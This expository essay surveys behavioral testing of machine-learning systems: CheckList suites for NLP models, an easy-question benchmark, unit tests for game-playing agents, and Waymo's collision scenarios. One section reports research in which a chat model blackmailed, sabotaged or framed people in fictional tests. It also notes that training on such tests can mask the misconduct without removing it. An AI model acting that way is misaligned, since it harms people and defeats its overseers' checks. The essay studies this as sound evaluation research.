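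Whether BERT's failure on neutral sentences counts against it depends on the purpose of the test. An airline that wants to sort its incoming messages, many of which are plain questions, should reject the model, though the fault lies with whoever chose training data without a neutral label. The same test is a bad way for a researcher to find out whether BERT can handle negation, because the model has no neutral label to give. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the poor results on neutral sentences to the use of only two labels, and they set such tests aside before concluding that the research models did better than the commercial ones on almost everything else.

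The missing label doesn't excuse every result it touches. On sentences of the form "I am a black woman", the commercial classifiers always answered "neutral", which is correct. BERT had to pick a side, and it picked "negative" for black, atheist, gay and lesbian people and "positive" for Asian and straight people. The two-label training explains why it took a side at all, but not which one. (The commercial classifiers' pass is also worth less than it may seem. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, it shows only that these products are not unfair enough to fail a very simple test.)

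Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released CheckList files label pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates, so a model that correctly told them apart would fail. RoBERTa's published failure rate was 100 percent both on questions of this kind and on pairs such as "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and its reverse, which really are duplicates. A wrong label in the first test would explain why a model could fail both completely, though RoBERTa may instead have taken the first kind of pair for duplicates and the second kind for different questions.

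A similar slip appears in a newer framework. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, adapted CheckList to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two chat models of 2024 and 2025. They write each test as a rule

g(P(x)) = P(f(x)),

where *P* is the model, *f* changes the input and *g* describes how the output should change. For negation, *g* is supposed to reverse the answer. Their example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon", which means the same thing. Applied literally, the rule would fail a model that correctly said no both times.

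### Template sentences and real text

A common objection to test suites of this kind is that a model may fail because the phrasing is odd, in which case its failures are weak evidence of how it will handle text in actual use. For example, customers are unlikely to write "this is not an international flight" to an airline, and "It isn't a lousy customer service" is barely English. A further problem for BERT and RoBERTa is that they were fine-tuned on film reviews but tested on sentences about air travel.

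Ribeiro and colleagues reply that invariance and directional tests start from real tweets, so only the change is artificial. Some of the worst failures they report come from these tests. When they replaced one place name with another, Google's classifier changed its label in 20.8 percent of the tweets. When they added a plainly negative phrase such as "You are lame.", the classifier's score became noticeably more positive in 34.6 percent of them. They also argue that the template sentences should be easy. Failures on a challenge set of extreme cases can be excused, but a model that can handle what real customers write should also handle "The food is not poor".

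Their table of results offers a better answer. It includes a test of equally short and artificial sentences about airlines that contain no negation, such as "I despised that aircraft". BERT failed none of these and RoBERTa failed 0.2 percent. Both models could therefore handle stiff sentences about aircraft, so BERT's 84.8 percent failure rate on negation at the end of a sentence needs another explanation. This answer is a little weaker for Google's classifier, which failed 15 percent of the sentences without negation. Besides, a real passenger could well write "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

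Tests that start from real text can also be flawed, because changing a sentence automatically can make it as strange as one built from a template. Racharak and colleagues built their tests from 50 real chat messages and 50 existing questions. One of their changes turns "I'm so tired" into "Not sure how it was like before but now I'm so tired", and another produces a question about whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami "quickly". With only 50 originals per task, a single failure on one kind of change also moves the failure rate for that change by 2 percentage points.

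The objection is still right that template sentences, like other hand-picked tests, do not show how often a skill matters in use. Nearly one sentence in five in the movie reviews contained a negation, but BERT still got most of those sentences right, so its weakness with negation reduced its accuracy only slightly. The same weakness would reduce accuracy more on text with fewer other clues, such as one-line messages to an airline.

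### Easy questions that must come out right every time

Models have improved so much since 2020 that a test of basic skills now has to detect occasional slips. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google released in November, tests 18 current models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a photograph and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions are grouped into families of four closely related ones, and each family tests one narrow skill, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule.

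Each model receives three scores. The ordinary score is the share of questions it answers correctly on a single try. The ceiling measures whether it can succeed at least once in several tries. The floor counts a family as passed only if the model gets all four variants right on every repeated try. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try and 100 percent on the ceiling, but their floor scores averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. These models could therefore do every kind of task in the exam, but not reliably. Among all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

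Some of the drop from 97 to 86 percent occurs because a model passes a family only if all its answers in that family are correct. If the exam asks each of the four variants four times, a family requires sixteen correct answers. With an independent 97 percent chance on each answer, a model would pass about 61 percent of families (0.97^16). The measured 86 percent is much higher, which means that the errors are concentrated in particular families. All wrong answers fall in the 14 percent of families that a model fails. If about 3 percent of all answers are wrong, then roughly one answer in five is wrong within those families. A developer can examine these families as specific weak spots.

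On Humanity's First Exam, errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31 percent of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23 percent to miscounted objects. Visual errors make up such a large share partly because 316 of the 544 questions come with an image, but those questions still produced about twice as many errors per question as the text-only ones.

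The exam does not measure how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. They began with mistakes that people had shared on social media after new models came out, and used these to list skills to test. They then wrote new questions and kept one only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. A random sample of easy questions would almost certainly produce a higher floor. The filter also biases the ranking somewhat, because it selects for the weaknesses of those five models and not for those of models released later.

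The exam tests some skills with only a few families of questions. Causal reasoning has two, so a model can only score 0, 50 or 100 percent on it, and commonsense physics has four. A CheckList template can produce hundreds of sentences about one skill. But a person wrote each of the exam's seed questions to look like something a user might ask, which partly answers the objection about artificial text.

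Rojas reports that Google is keeping 432 of the 544 questions private, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

### What a pass is worth after training on the tests

Just as a programmer corrects the line of code that made a test fail, a developer can train a learned policy on examples like the ones it failed, and CheckList's templates can produce thousands of them. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried this with CheckList's own suites. They split the sentences of every test into training and evaluation sets, then trained BERT models on the training sets and measured them on the evaluation sets. The models had not seen the evaluation sentences before, but they had trained on others made from the same templates. Luz de Araujo and Roth then repeated the experiment, leaving out of training first certain tests, then whole capabilities, and finally one of the three test types.

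Their main measure, *G*, is the harmonic mean of the pass rate *s* on the suite and the accuracy *a* on ordinary held-out data, G = 2sa/(s + a). Solving for the pass rate gives

s = Ga / (2a − G).

For the sentiment classifier, this leads to the following pass rates, in percent:

| | Trained on reviews only | Then on the tests | Then on tests and reviews mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out reviews | 92 | 82 | 91 |
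| New sentences from tests used in training | 61 | 100 | 97 |
| Tests left out of training | 61 | 91 | 89 |
| Capabilities left out of training | 61 | 80 | 72 |
| Test types left out of training | 61 | 55 | 60 |

The classifier lost more than nine points of accuracy on real reviews, and it was less reliable the further a test lay from those it had trained on. A developer who looked only at new sentences from familiar templates would have missed both problems and believed the classifier was perfect. Still, its score on capabilities absent from training rose substantially, from 61 to 80 percent. Some of that gain probably came from the missing label, because the classifier learned from the suite that an answer can be neutral. The other two tasks had no missing label, and their gains on unfamiliar capabilities were small or absent.

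Training on one template can damage a related skill. A model trained to label pairs like "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" as duplicates will tend to give the same label to "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?", which differ in meaning. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that a model trained on neither test could do better on one of them than a model trained on the other.

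The worst case was reading comprehension. After training on the tests alone, a model passed around 90 percent of the suite, but the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.6 to 3.8 percent. Some of these models learned to answer with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. Such an answer doesn't change when someone adds a typo to the question, so it always passes an invariance test. A sentiment classifier trained without any minimum functionality tests also learned a shortcut, labelling 95 percent of real reviews negative but almost none of the template sentences. Mixing ordinary data into the training prevented most of this damage, but Luz de Araujo and Roth still advise against training on behavioral tests.

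Those were small models with narrow tasks. More recently, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested the conduct of Claude Sonnet 4, a chat model that Anthropic released in 2025. The tests place the model in fictional situations where it can reach a goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22 percent of runs on average. After training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaves well, the rate fell to 15 percent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this material, to about 1 percent.

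The problem had nearly disappeared on the test, but a separate automated audit, which looks for bad behavior in other kinds of situations, showed no improvement from this kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

They got a better result with material that did not resemble the tests. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model only has to answer thoughtfully. The same improvement on the tests took one twenty-eighth as much text, and this time the model also did better on the audit. The unfamiliar format may not be the only reason. Claude Sonnet 4 itself had first rewritten every answer in the advice examples to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

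Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train on a test when the fault is narrow, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The test then covers the whole problem, so passing it means that the problem is solved. The blackmail scenarios, however, were meant as a sample of something much broader, and a sample stops being informative once the model has trained on it.

The same score can therefore mean different things for different models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on these scenarios. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The models after Haiku 4.5 had not trained on such scenarios, so their perfect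 scores are better evidence that they behave well elsewhere.

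## Unit tests for reinforcement-learning agents

A CheckList test evaluates a model's answers to single texts. An agent in a game acts many times, and each action changes what it observes next, so one action seldom shows whether it is playing well. A cook who picks up an onion may be starting a soup or about to put the onion down again. A unit test for an agent therefore consists of a starting state, the behavior of any partner, a success condition and a time limit. For example, a tester can place a finished soup on a counter, make the partner stand still, and pass the agent if it delivers the soup within a set number of steps. Without the time limit, an agent moving at random would eventually pass.

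The score is again the share of successes over repeated rollouts. For an agent that passes half the time, the score's standard error is 9 percentage points with 30 rollouts and 7 with 50.

The tester also needs a way to put the environment into the chosen state. In 2018 many researchers trained agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the original Atari games in an emulator. It gives the agent the screen and the score, but it offers no practical way to make changes such as removing one brick from a wall. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) provides rewritten versions of some of the games, so that a tester can stop a game at any point, edit its state and let the agent continue.

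### Breakout agents and their tunnels

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The game has two identical walls worth 432 points each, so a perfect score is 864. Foley and colleagues used PPO to train one agent for 10 million steps and another for 50 million. The first averaged 407 points (standard deviation 86), and the second averaged 777 points (standard deviation 154), or 90 percent of the maximum.

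The fastest way to score is to dig a tunnel through the wall. The ball then gets trapped between the bricks and the ceiling and knocks out many of them in quick succession. Mnih and colleagues had speculated that an earlier high-scoring agent was learning to do this. Foley and colleagues turned the idea into a written requirement and added two simpler ones:

- The agent quickly removes any brick that is the only one left.
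- It returns the ball whatever angle the ball starts from.
- It quickly opens tunnels to the roof.

Each condition, such as one starting angle or one remaining brick, had 30 trials. The agent had a single life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play.

The agents did best on the requirement about angles. The longer-trained agent cleared the whole wall at least once in 30 trials from almost every angle, including many at which the ball had never started in training. Both agents scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, as any player would, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever. However, "at least once in 30" is a lenient standard, and the scores varied widely. When the ball started out nearly vertically, the longer-trained agent sometimes kept hitting it straight up and down from the middle of the paddle without making progress.

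When only one brick remained, the agent's median time to remove it ranged from 20 to 400 steps, depending on where the brick was. More training increased the number of bricks the agent could remove quickly, but the slowest bricks took as long as before. The slowest bricks also formed no obvious pattern, such as the left-right symmetry one would expect of a player who can aim.

To test the tunnel requirement, Foley and colleagues set up boards on which a tunnel was complete except for one brick, repeating this for every brick in the wall. An agent that understood tunnels would aim for the nearly finished one wherever it was. Each of the tested agents sent the ball to the same place regardless of the board. The agent with less training favored the right side, and the other favored the center column.

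An agent with a fixed habit of hitting the center column will open a tunnel there in an ordinary game, and the score will jump when the ball goes through. The video and the high score would look the same if the agent had been looking for a way through, so only an altered board can separate the two explanations. Foley and colleagues tested just two agents, so their result doesn't show what Mnih and colleagues' agent had learned. They also never set a number for "quickly" and judged the result from a graph of median times, although the difference in this case was large enough to judge that way.

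The figure of 777 is still valid. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that it is reasonable for an agent to fit the game it trained on as closely as possible if it will only ever play that game. The tests matter when someone wants to claim that the agent has a skill, or to use it where the board may look different.

### Writing a test suite for Overcooked

The Breakout agents play alone, but Overcooked agents play with a partner, so a tester also has to decide what the partner does. Knott and colleagues sorted their tests by how much the right action depends on the partner's behavior.

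In a state test, the right action hardly depends on who the partner is. If the partner already has a dish and the agent is in the best position to fetch an onion for the pot, the agent should fetch the onion. In a partner test, the right action depends on what the partner is doing at that moment. If a stubborn partner is carrying soup to the serving counter and the agent is in the way, the agent should step aside. The third category covers partners whom the agent can understand only by remembering what they did earlier. A partner who has left the keyboard looks the same in any single frame as one who has paused to think. The agent should notice that the partner remains inactive and deliver the soup itself.

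Knott and colleagues began by brainstorming situations in each category, such as a cooked soup that nobody has delivered, a counter crowded with objects, or a partner who has only just learned the game. They then looked for one or two specific positions in which the right move would be obvious to a person with enough time to think. (They dropped the few situations that had no obviously right move.) To find cases they had missed, they trained several agents, watched them play each other, and joined in themselves, deliberately playing in ways that people normally wouldn't. The finished suite has ten kinds of test:

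| Category | Situation | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| State | The agent is in an unlikely place | Carry on as normal |
| State | An unlikely number of objects are on the counters | Carry on as normal |
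| Partner | The partner blocks the supply of something the agent needs | Take one from a counter |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own down |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Partner, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

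Some of these tests involve habits that training can produce. In its simplified kitchen, *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* found that pairs trained with a standard algorithm always ended up with one agent that avoided moving and left the work to the other. The original pairs earned high rewards, but two idle agents did badly together because neither took over when its partner stood still.

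The team developed its method on kitchens from earlier research, then designed four new ones so that it would not report results on the same kitchens. Bottleneck has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the shortest route for carrying things runs through a gap in the middle that usually has room for one cook. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach, but the cooks have to get around them.

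Knott and colleagues compared the test scores with the validation reward, the mean reward an agent earns with 20 partners it did not train with. Ten of these partners were cloned models, neural networks trained to predict a person's next action from recordings of two people playing. The team had only about 30 recorded games per kitchen and used half of them for the validation partners. The other ten were planners, hand-written programs that pick a task from a list, such as "deliver the soup", and then walk over and do it. Each planner has settings for human habits, including how often it pauses, how far it looks ahead and whether it gives way when two cooks collide.

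### Where the tests and the reward disagreed

Before running the experiments, Knott and colleagues predicted that the two measures would often disagree. They also made a prediction about each of several training methods that might make agents more robust. They trained five agents with each method, each from a different random starting point, and averaged the results over the four kitchens.

The unit tests and the validation reward differed most clearly when the starting positions of training games changed. An agent that always starts from the same position and finds a good routine has little reason to explore further, so it may never learn to handle, for example, a stray dish on a counter. Knott and colleagues therefore started each training game from a position taken from the human recordings. As they had predicted, the agents did better on the state tests, and also in nearly all the other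 comparisons. But the validation reward stayed level for agents trained with cloned partners and fell for those trained with planners, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have abandoned the method.

Mixing the training partners had the opposite effect. Agents trained with ten cloned models and ten planners earned a clearly higher validation reward than agents trained with twenty cloned models, but did about equally well on the tests. The mixture had been expected to beat either type alone. The higher reward is suspect because the validation partners were also half cloned models and half planners, the same mixture these agents had trained with. Moreover, the whole gain came from one kitchen, Bottleneck.

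Training with a single planner instead of a single cloned partner left the reward almost unchanged. Scores on state tests improved, as predicted, but scores on partner tests stayed the same or fell. Knott and colleagues infer that the agent could cope with more states but had become less capable on average, which they could not have seen from the reward. When training also began from varied positions, the average advantage on state tests across the kitchens disappeared.

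In other comparisons, the two measures agreed. Training with twenty cloned models instead of one raised both. Training with twenty planners instead of one typically made no difference or lowered both, although the team had expected a larger group of partners to help. They suspect the planners differed so much that the agent could not learn to play with all of them. Some agreement is to be expected, because a method that makes an agent generally more capable should raise its score on any sensible measure.

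None of the trained agents scored above 65 percent on the tests. The averages also hide exceptions, such as in Center Pots, where agents that trained with a planner did worse on the partner tests when their training started from varied positions.

### A planner that passes most of the tests

Low scores for every trained agent could mean that the tests are unfair. To check, Knott and colleagues ran one of their planners on the suite, with its settings chosen to make it as capable as possible. It scored 86 percent on state tests, 95 percent on partner tests and 75 percent on tests with memory. The tests are therefore passable, and the trained agents' low scores reflect faults in the agents.

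This check provides limited evidence because the same people wrote the planner and the tests. A program that works through a list of tasks such as delivering the soup will naturally do well on tests of whether an agent delivers the soup. The result shows that the suite fits its designers' idea of sensible play, but not whether people would enjoy or benefit from playing with such a cook.

The planner scored 75 percent in the third category, though Knott and colleagues had expected it to do poorly. It has no memory, apart from a rule that makes it act at random when it has been stuck for a while, so its score suggests that an agent can pass most of these tests without remembering anything. For example, an agent that always delivers any soup within reach will pass the test with the stationary partner, whether or not it has noticed that the partner is idle. A high score in this category is therefore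 weak evidence that an agent keeps track of its partner.

Knott and colleagues also tested the best cloned model for each kitchen, along with planners whose settings they had fitted to the human recordings:

| | Cloned models | Planners fitted to human play |
|---|---|---|
| Validation reward | 71.8 | 77.7 |
| State tests passed | 21% | 81% |
| Partner tests passed | 45% | 74% |
| Tests with memory passed | 29% | 53% |

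The rewards differ by 8 percent, but the planners passed almost four times as many state tests. This contrast, the most striking in the study, also casts doubt on the validation reward. People surely don't fail four out of five tests in which the right move is obvious, so the cloned models must imitate people poorly in unusual states, probably because such states hardly occur in the recordings. Since these models make up half of the validation partners, the reward is a weak measure of how well an agent would play with a person once a game reaches an unusual state.

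### Which measure predicts success with people

These results don't show which measure to believe when one rises and the other falls, since a suite of irrelevant tests would also disagree with the reward. The deciding evidence is how well the agents do with real players. Even *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), which uses a cloned human model for automatic scoring, treats games with people as the "gold standard".

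Knott and colleagues did try games with people at an early stage, but the results were too noisy to use without very large samples. A rough calculation shows why. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference δ between two agents at 95 percent confidence, when returns have a standard deviation *s*, each agent needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / δ²

games with separate groups of players. If returns vary by 40 points, or two soups, and the agents differ by half a soup, this comes to about 250 games for each agent. It takes fewer if the same people play with both agents. The study therefore contains no evidence on which measure predicts success with people, and later work on Overcooked has supplied only indirect evidence, since it did not use this test suite. On the whole it favors hand-picked situations and partners over an average taken with cloned human models, but not by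 much.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report results in *OvercookedV2* that agree with the unit tests on the value of varied starting positions. They trained ten agents separately, each with a copy of itself as its partner, and then paired every agent with the others. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies but only 59 with other agents. When training games began from a range of mid-game positions, the average with other agents rose to 140. It also rose from 96 to 198 and from 138 to 193 in two other kitchens, but barely changed in the remaining two, where the agents already worked well together.

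The same kind of training left Knott and colleagues' validation reward unchanged or lowered it, but greatly improved Gessler and colleagues' average score with other partners. Those partners were also artificial, however. Gessler and colleagues took the starting positions from games between the agents that would later play together, so each agent practiced in the situations its future partners would create. Knott and colleagues used positions from games between people, which may not resemble games between a person and an agent.

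Gessler and colleagues also report that agents published earlier by other researchers stop making progress when a human partner leaves plates on several counters, even in the simplest kitchen. The agents stand in a corner, or repeatedly pick up the same onion and put it down. Knott and colleagues' suite includes this situation, with too many objects on the counters, so at least one of its tests describes a failure that real players can trigger, though how often they do so is unknown.

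The most direct comparison comes from Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?* They took agents from four published training methods, named COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, and had them play in Counter Circuit with three kinds of partner. One was a script that kept placing onions on the middle counter for the agent to pick up and cook. This is close to one of Knott and colleagues' partner tests, except that the agent earns a score and does not simply pass or fail. The other partners were a learned model of human play and real people, 31 of whom took part in the main study. The mean rewards were:

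| Agent | Scripted partner | Human model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 100 | 76 |
| MEP | 43 | 140 | 50 |
| HSP | 0 | 160 | 41 |
| FCP | 0 | 100 | 23 |

The human model ranked HSP first and COLE joint last, but in games with people COLE was the best agent and HSP came third. The script separated the two agents that did better with people from the two that did worse. This is only weak evidence, because with four agents a random split into a better and a worse pair would be right one time in six. The human model did better in a second kitchen, where neither cook can make soup alone. It ranked COLE, one of the two best agents with people, first and FCP last, and FCP also came last in the games with people.

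Biswas and colleagues also counted how often one cook used an object the other had provided and that object ended up in a delivered soup. In games with people, this count had a correlation of 0.81 with reward in the kitchen that requires cooperation, but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything. The agents in Counter Circuit failed to take up between 70 and 98 percent of their human partners' attempts to cooperate. A capable person can make up for such a partner and still earn the team a respectable score, so even the average reward with real people can fail to reveal faults that partner tests are designed to detect.

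People do not always prefer the agents that score highest with them. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) had 80 people play with several kinds of agent and rate each one. The highest-scoring agents were trained with E3T, a method that uses the same kitchen in which people will later play with the agent. The players preferred agents that had trained on a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens but never on that one. They rated these agents as more adaptable and less frustrating, although the teams delivered less soup.

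Jha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an agent that adapts to a person who is playing badly will score less than one that ignores the person and keeps cooking. The other is that the preferred agents bumped into people less often and were better at getting out of their way. Moving aside is one of the ten behaviors in Knott and colleagues' suite, so a hand-written test might have predicted the ratings better than the reward did. But the comparison covers only a handful of agents, which differed in many other ways, and nobody ran the test on them.

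Sometimes all the measures agree. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added a varied group of partners to the training on varied kitchens, and 73 people played with six kinds of agent. The new method earned the highest average reward with unfamiliar AI partners, cloned human models and people, and the players also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. A developer who had only the average with artificial partners would have picked the right agent. This resembles the cases in which Knott and colleagues' two measures agreed, since a method that is better at nearly everything will do best on any measure. The comparison also left out E3T, the method whose score and ratings had disagreed in the earlier study.

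*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines hand-picked partners with an average score. Wang and colleagues object that cloned models do not behave like real people, and that a plain mean return ignores how much more some partners contribute than others. A person chooses which game events a partner should favor or avoid. The partner learns this habit through a bonus or penalty for those events, while the ordinary game reward keeps it from sabotaging the team. The method then selects, from many such partners, a set that calls for different responses. It compares the agent's return with each partner to that of an agent trained specifically to play with that partner, so that a weak partner doesn't count against the agent being tested. Wang and colleagues report that the results were consistent with those from games with people.

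## Scenario tests for self-driving vehicles

Testers of self-driving cars write scenarios to specify how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around the car behave, much as testers of an Overcooked agent have to decide how its partner behaves. A scenario describes a course of events on the road, including these people's actions, and leaves the tested car to respond. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) defines a test case as a scenario together with criteria for passing and failing, which is also how unit tests for agents work.

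### One cut-in at four levels of detail

PEGASUS, a German research project on automated highway driving, sorted scenarios by how much detail they contain. It distinguished functional, logical and concrete scenarios, and later work added an abstract level between the functional and the logical. In a cut-in, another car changes lanes just in front of the tested car. At each level it might look like this:

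| Level | Form | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A sentence | On a dry highway, a slower car moves into the tested car's lane a short distance ahead. |
| Abstract | Formal statements without numbers | B is in the lane to the right of A, ahead of A and slower than A. B changes to A's lane and stays ahead of A. |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Speed of A: 25 to 35 m/s. Closing speed: 0 to 15 m/s. Gap when B enters the lane: 5 to 50 m. |
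| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Speed of A: 30 m/s. Closing speed: 10 m/s. Gap: 20 m. |

People can discuss the functional version without knowing any software, and a program can read the abstract version and combine it with others. The logical version represents a family of events and can include the probability of each value, measured on real roads, but only the concrete version can be run as a test.

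The three ranges in the table, divided into steps of one unit, give 11 × 16 × 46 = 8,096 concrete scenarios, and adding ten kinds of weather would make 80,960. Testers therefore run only some of the scenarios and assume that similar values lead to similar results. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that this assumption is safe for cars that rely on machine learning. A car that brakes in time at gaps of 20 and 22 meters could still fail at 21. Picking the most common values doesn't solve the problem either, because an unlikely combination may be dangerous.

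### Collisions that a good driver could avoid

In the concrete scenario, the gap of 20 meters closes at 10 meters per second, so the cars will collide in 2 seconds if nobody reacts. Suppose the driver of A needs *t* = 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at *a* = 7 m/s², while B keeps its speed. With a closing speed of *v*, the driver needs a gap of at least

d = v·t + v² / (2a) = 10 × 0.75 + 10² / (2 × 7) = 7.5 + 7.1 = 14.6 meters.

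If B cuts in 20 meters ahead of A, A's driver can avoid the collision by braking, with about 5 meters to spare. If B cuts in at 12 meters, braking can't prevent the collision. The gap has shrunk to 4.5 meters by the time A starts to brake, and A hits B at √(10² − 2 × 7 × 4.5) ≈ 6 meters per second, instead of 10 without braking.

"The car must not collide" is therefore a fair criterion for the first cut-in but an impossible one for the second. The criterion has to be based on what a good driver could achieve in the same position, which depends heavily on reaction time. At 20 meters, any driver who reacts within 1.29 seconds can stop in time, but at 12 meters the limit is 0.49 seconds. The reaction time assumed for a good driver thus determines which collisions count as failures.

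*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) cites an international standard that allows two kinds of criterion. One sets a maximum rate for a hazardous behavior, such as less than once in a given number of hours, and checking it takes a great deal of driving. The other requires the car to prevent any accident that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent, and a tester can apply it to a single event.

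### Where Waymo's scenarios come from

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its Collision Avoidance Testing tests the driving software in emergencies that someone else causes, for example by running a red light. Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, explain how the company assembled more than 13,000 such scenarios before it started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Of these scenarios, 48 percent involve a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest involve another vehicle.

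The engineers start with a formal vocabulary of road users, positions, maneuvers and traffic signals, much like the abstract level above. They list the combinations and drop those that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right, and those outside the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to drive). They then compare the list with police crash records and videos of crashes and near misses to make sure it includes every known kind of crash. The same data supply realistic speeds and accelerations.

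When Waymo prepares for a new city, its engineers start with the scenarios from the last one and look for differences. Its cars were 50 times more likely to come across more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds in San Francisco than in Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where it had operated earlier. The team therefore wrote scenarios in which someone suddenly leaves a crowd and steps in front of the car. In another new scenario, a pedestrian jumps out of the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

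Staff then act out most of the scenarios on a closed track, with mannequins where using people would be too dangerous. The car's sensors record the scene, and the recording becomes a simulation in which engineers can change speeds and positions to make the conflict more urgent. For events too risky or impractical to stage on a track, they generate the sensor data artificially. Each candidate version of the software runs through the whole set in simulation. To check the simulation, the team repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins, and the simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track does.

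Test drives on public roads supply further scenarios. When a safety driver takes over from the software, engineers can simulate what would have happened otherwise. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. The existing set had no scenario for 106 of them, or 25 percent. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a new way. Waymo added the missing scenarios, and Kusano and colleagues emphasize that the set already covered most of the events. However, a team with national crash databases and more than ten years of test driving had still failed to anticipate a quarter of the collisions.

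Collision Avoidance Testing deliberately excludes sensor failures and conflicts that Waymo's own car starts. It also includes relatively few scenarios that any attentive driver would handle easily, since those can't separate a good driver from a slightly worse one. In the cut-in example, a test with a gap of about 15 meters can distinguish a reaction time of 0.7 seconds from one of 0.8, but a test with a gap of 40 meters can't. Kusano and colleagues rely on Waymo's other methods to find failures in easy situations.

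### The attentive driver as a benchmark

Waymo's model of a good driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a driver who is sober and always looking in the right direction. Kusano and colleagues point out that no such person exists, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

NIEON's response time comes from data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. It follows a straight line,

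T = a + b·r,

where *r* is the time the surprising event takes to unfold and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. A pedestrian who leaps into the road gets a faster response than a car that gradually drifts out of its lane. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering *a*, and it uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. In the cut-in example, a response 0.25 seconds faster would reduce the gap that the driver needs from 14.6 to 12.1 meters, so more collisions would count as avoidable.

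In each of 35 groups of scenarios, such as vehicles that cut across the car's path at a right angle, Waymo's software must cause no more collisions than NIEON and no more "serious injury events", though it may do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios. A serious injury event is a collision in which the estimated probability of a serious injury exceeds 5 percent for collisions between vehicles, 1.5 percent for child pedestrians, or 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The software must also meet both requirements across all vehicle scenarios combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. The software for San Francisco and Phoenix passed.

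A group contains some 370 scenarios on average, so even this hand-built suite ends in aggregate scores. Within a group, the software can hit someone whom NIEON would have avoided and make up for it in other scenarios. Kusano and colleagues defend this by arguing that NIEON has an unfair advantage. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for NIEON and counts the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. Scoring by group is still much stricter than using a single total, which could hide poor behavior toward, say, cyclists. The scores are not crash rates because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often each occurs on the road.

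People also have to interpret the scores. In one group of scenarios with pedestrians, a new software version had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behavior to be more cautious and made no changes, since the group still met the criterion. That judgment may well be right, but Waymo accepted an increase in collisions on its own test after finding a favorable explanation.

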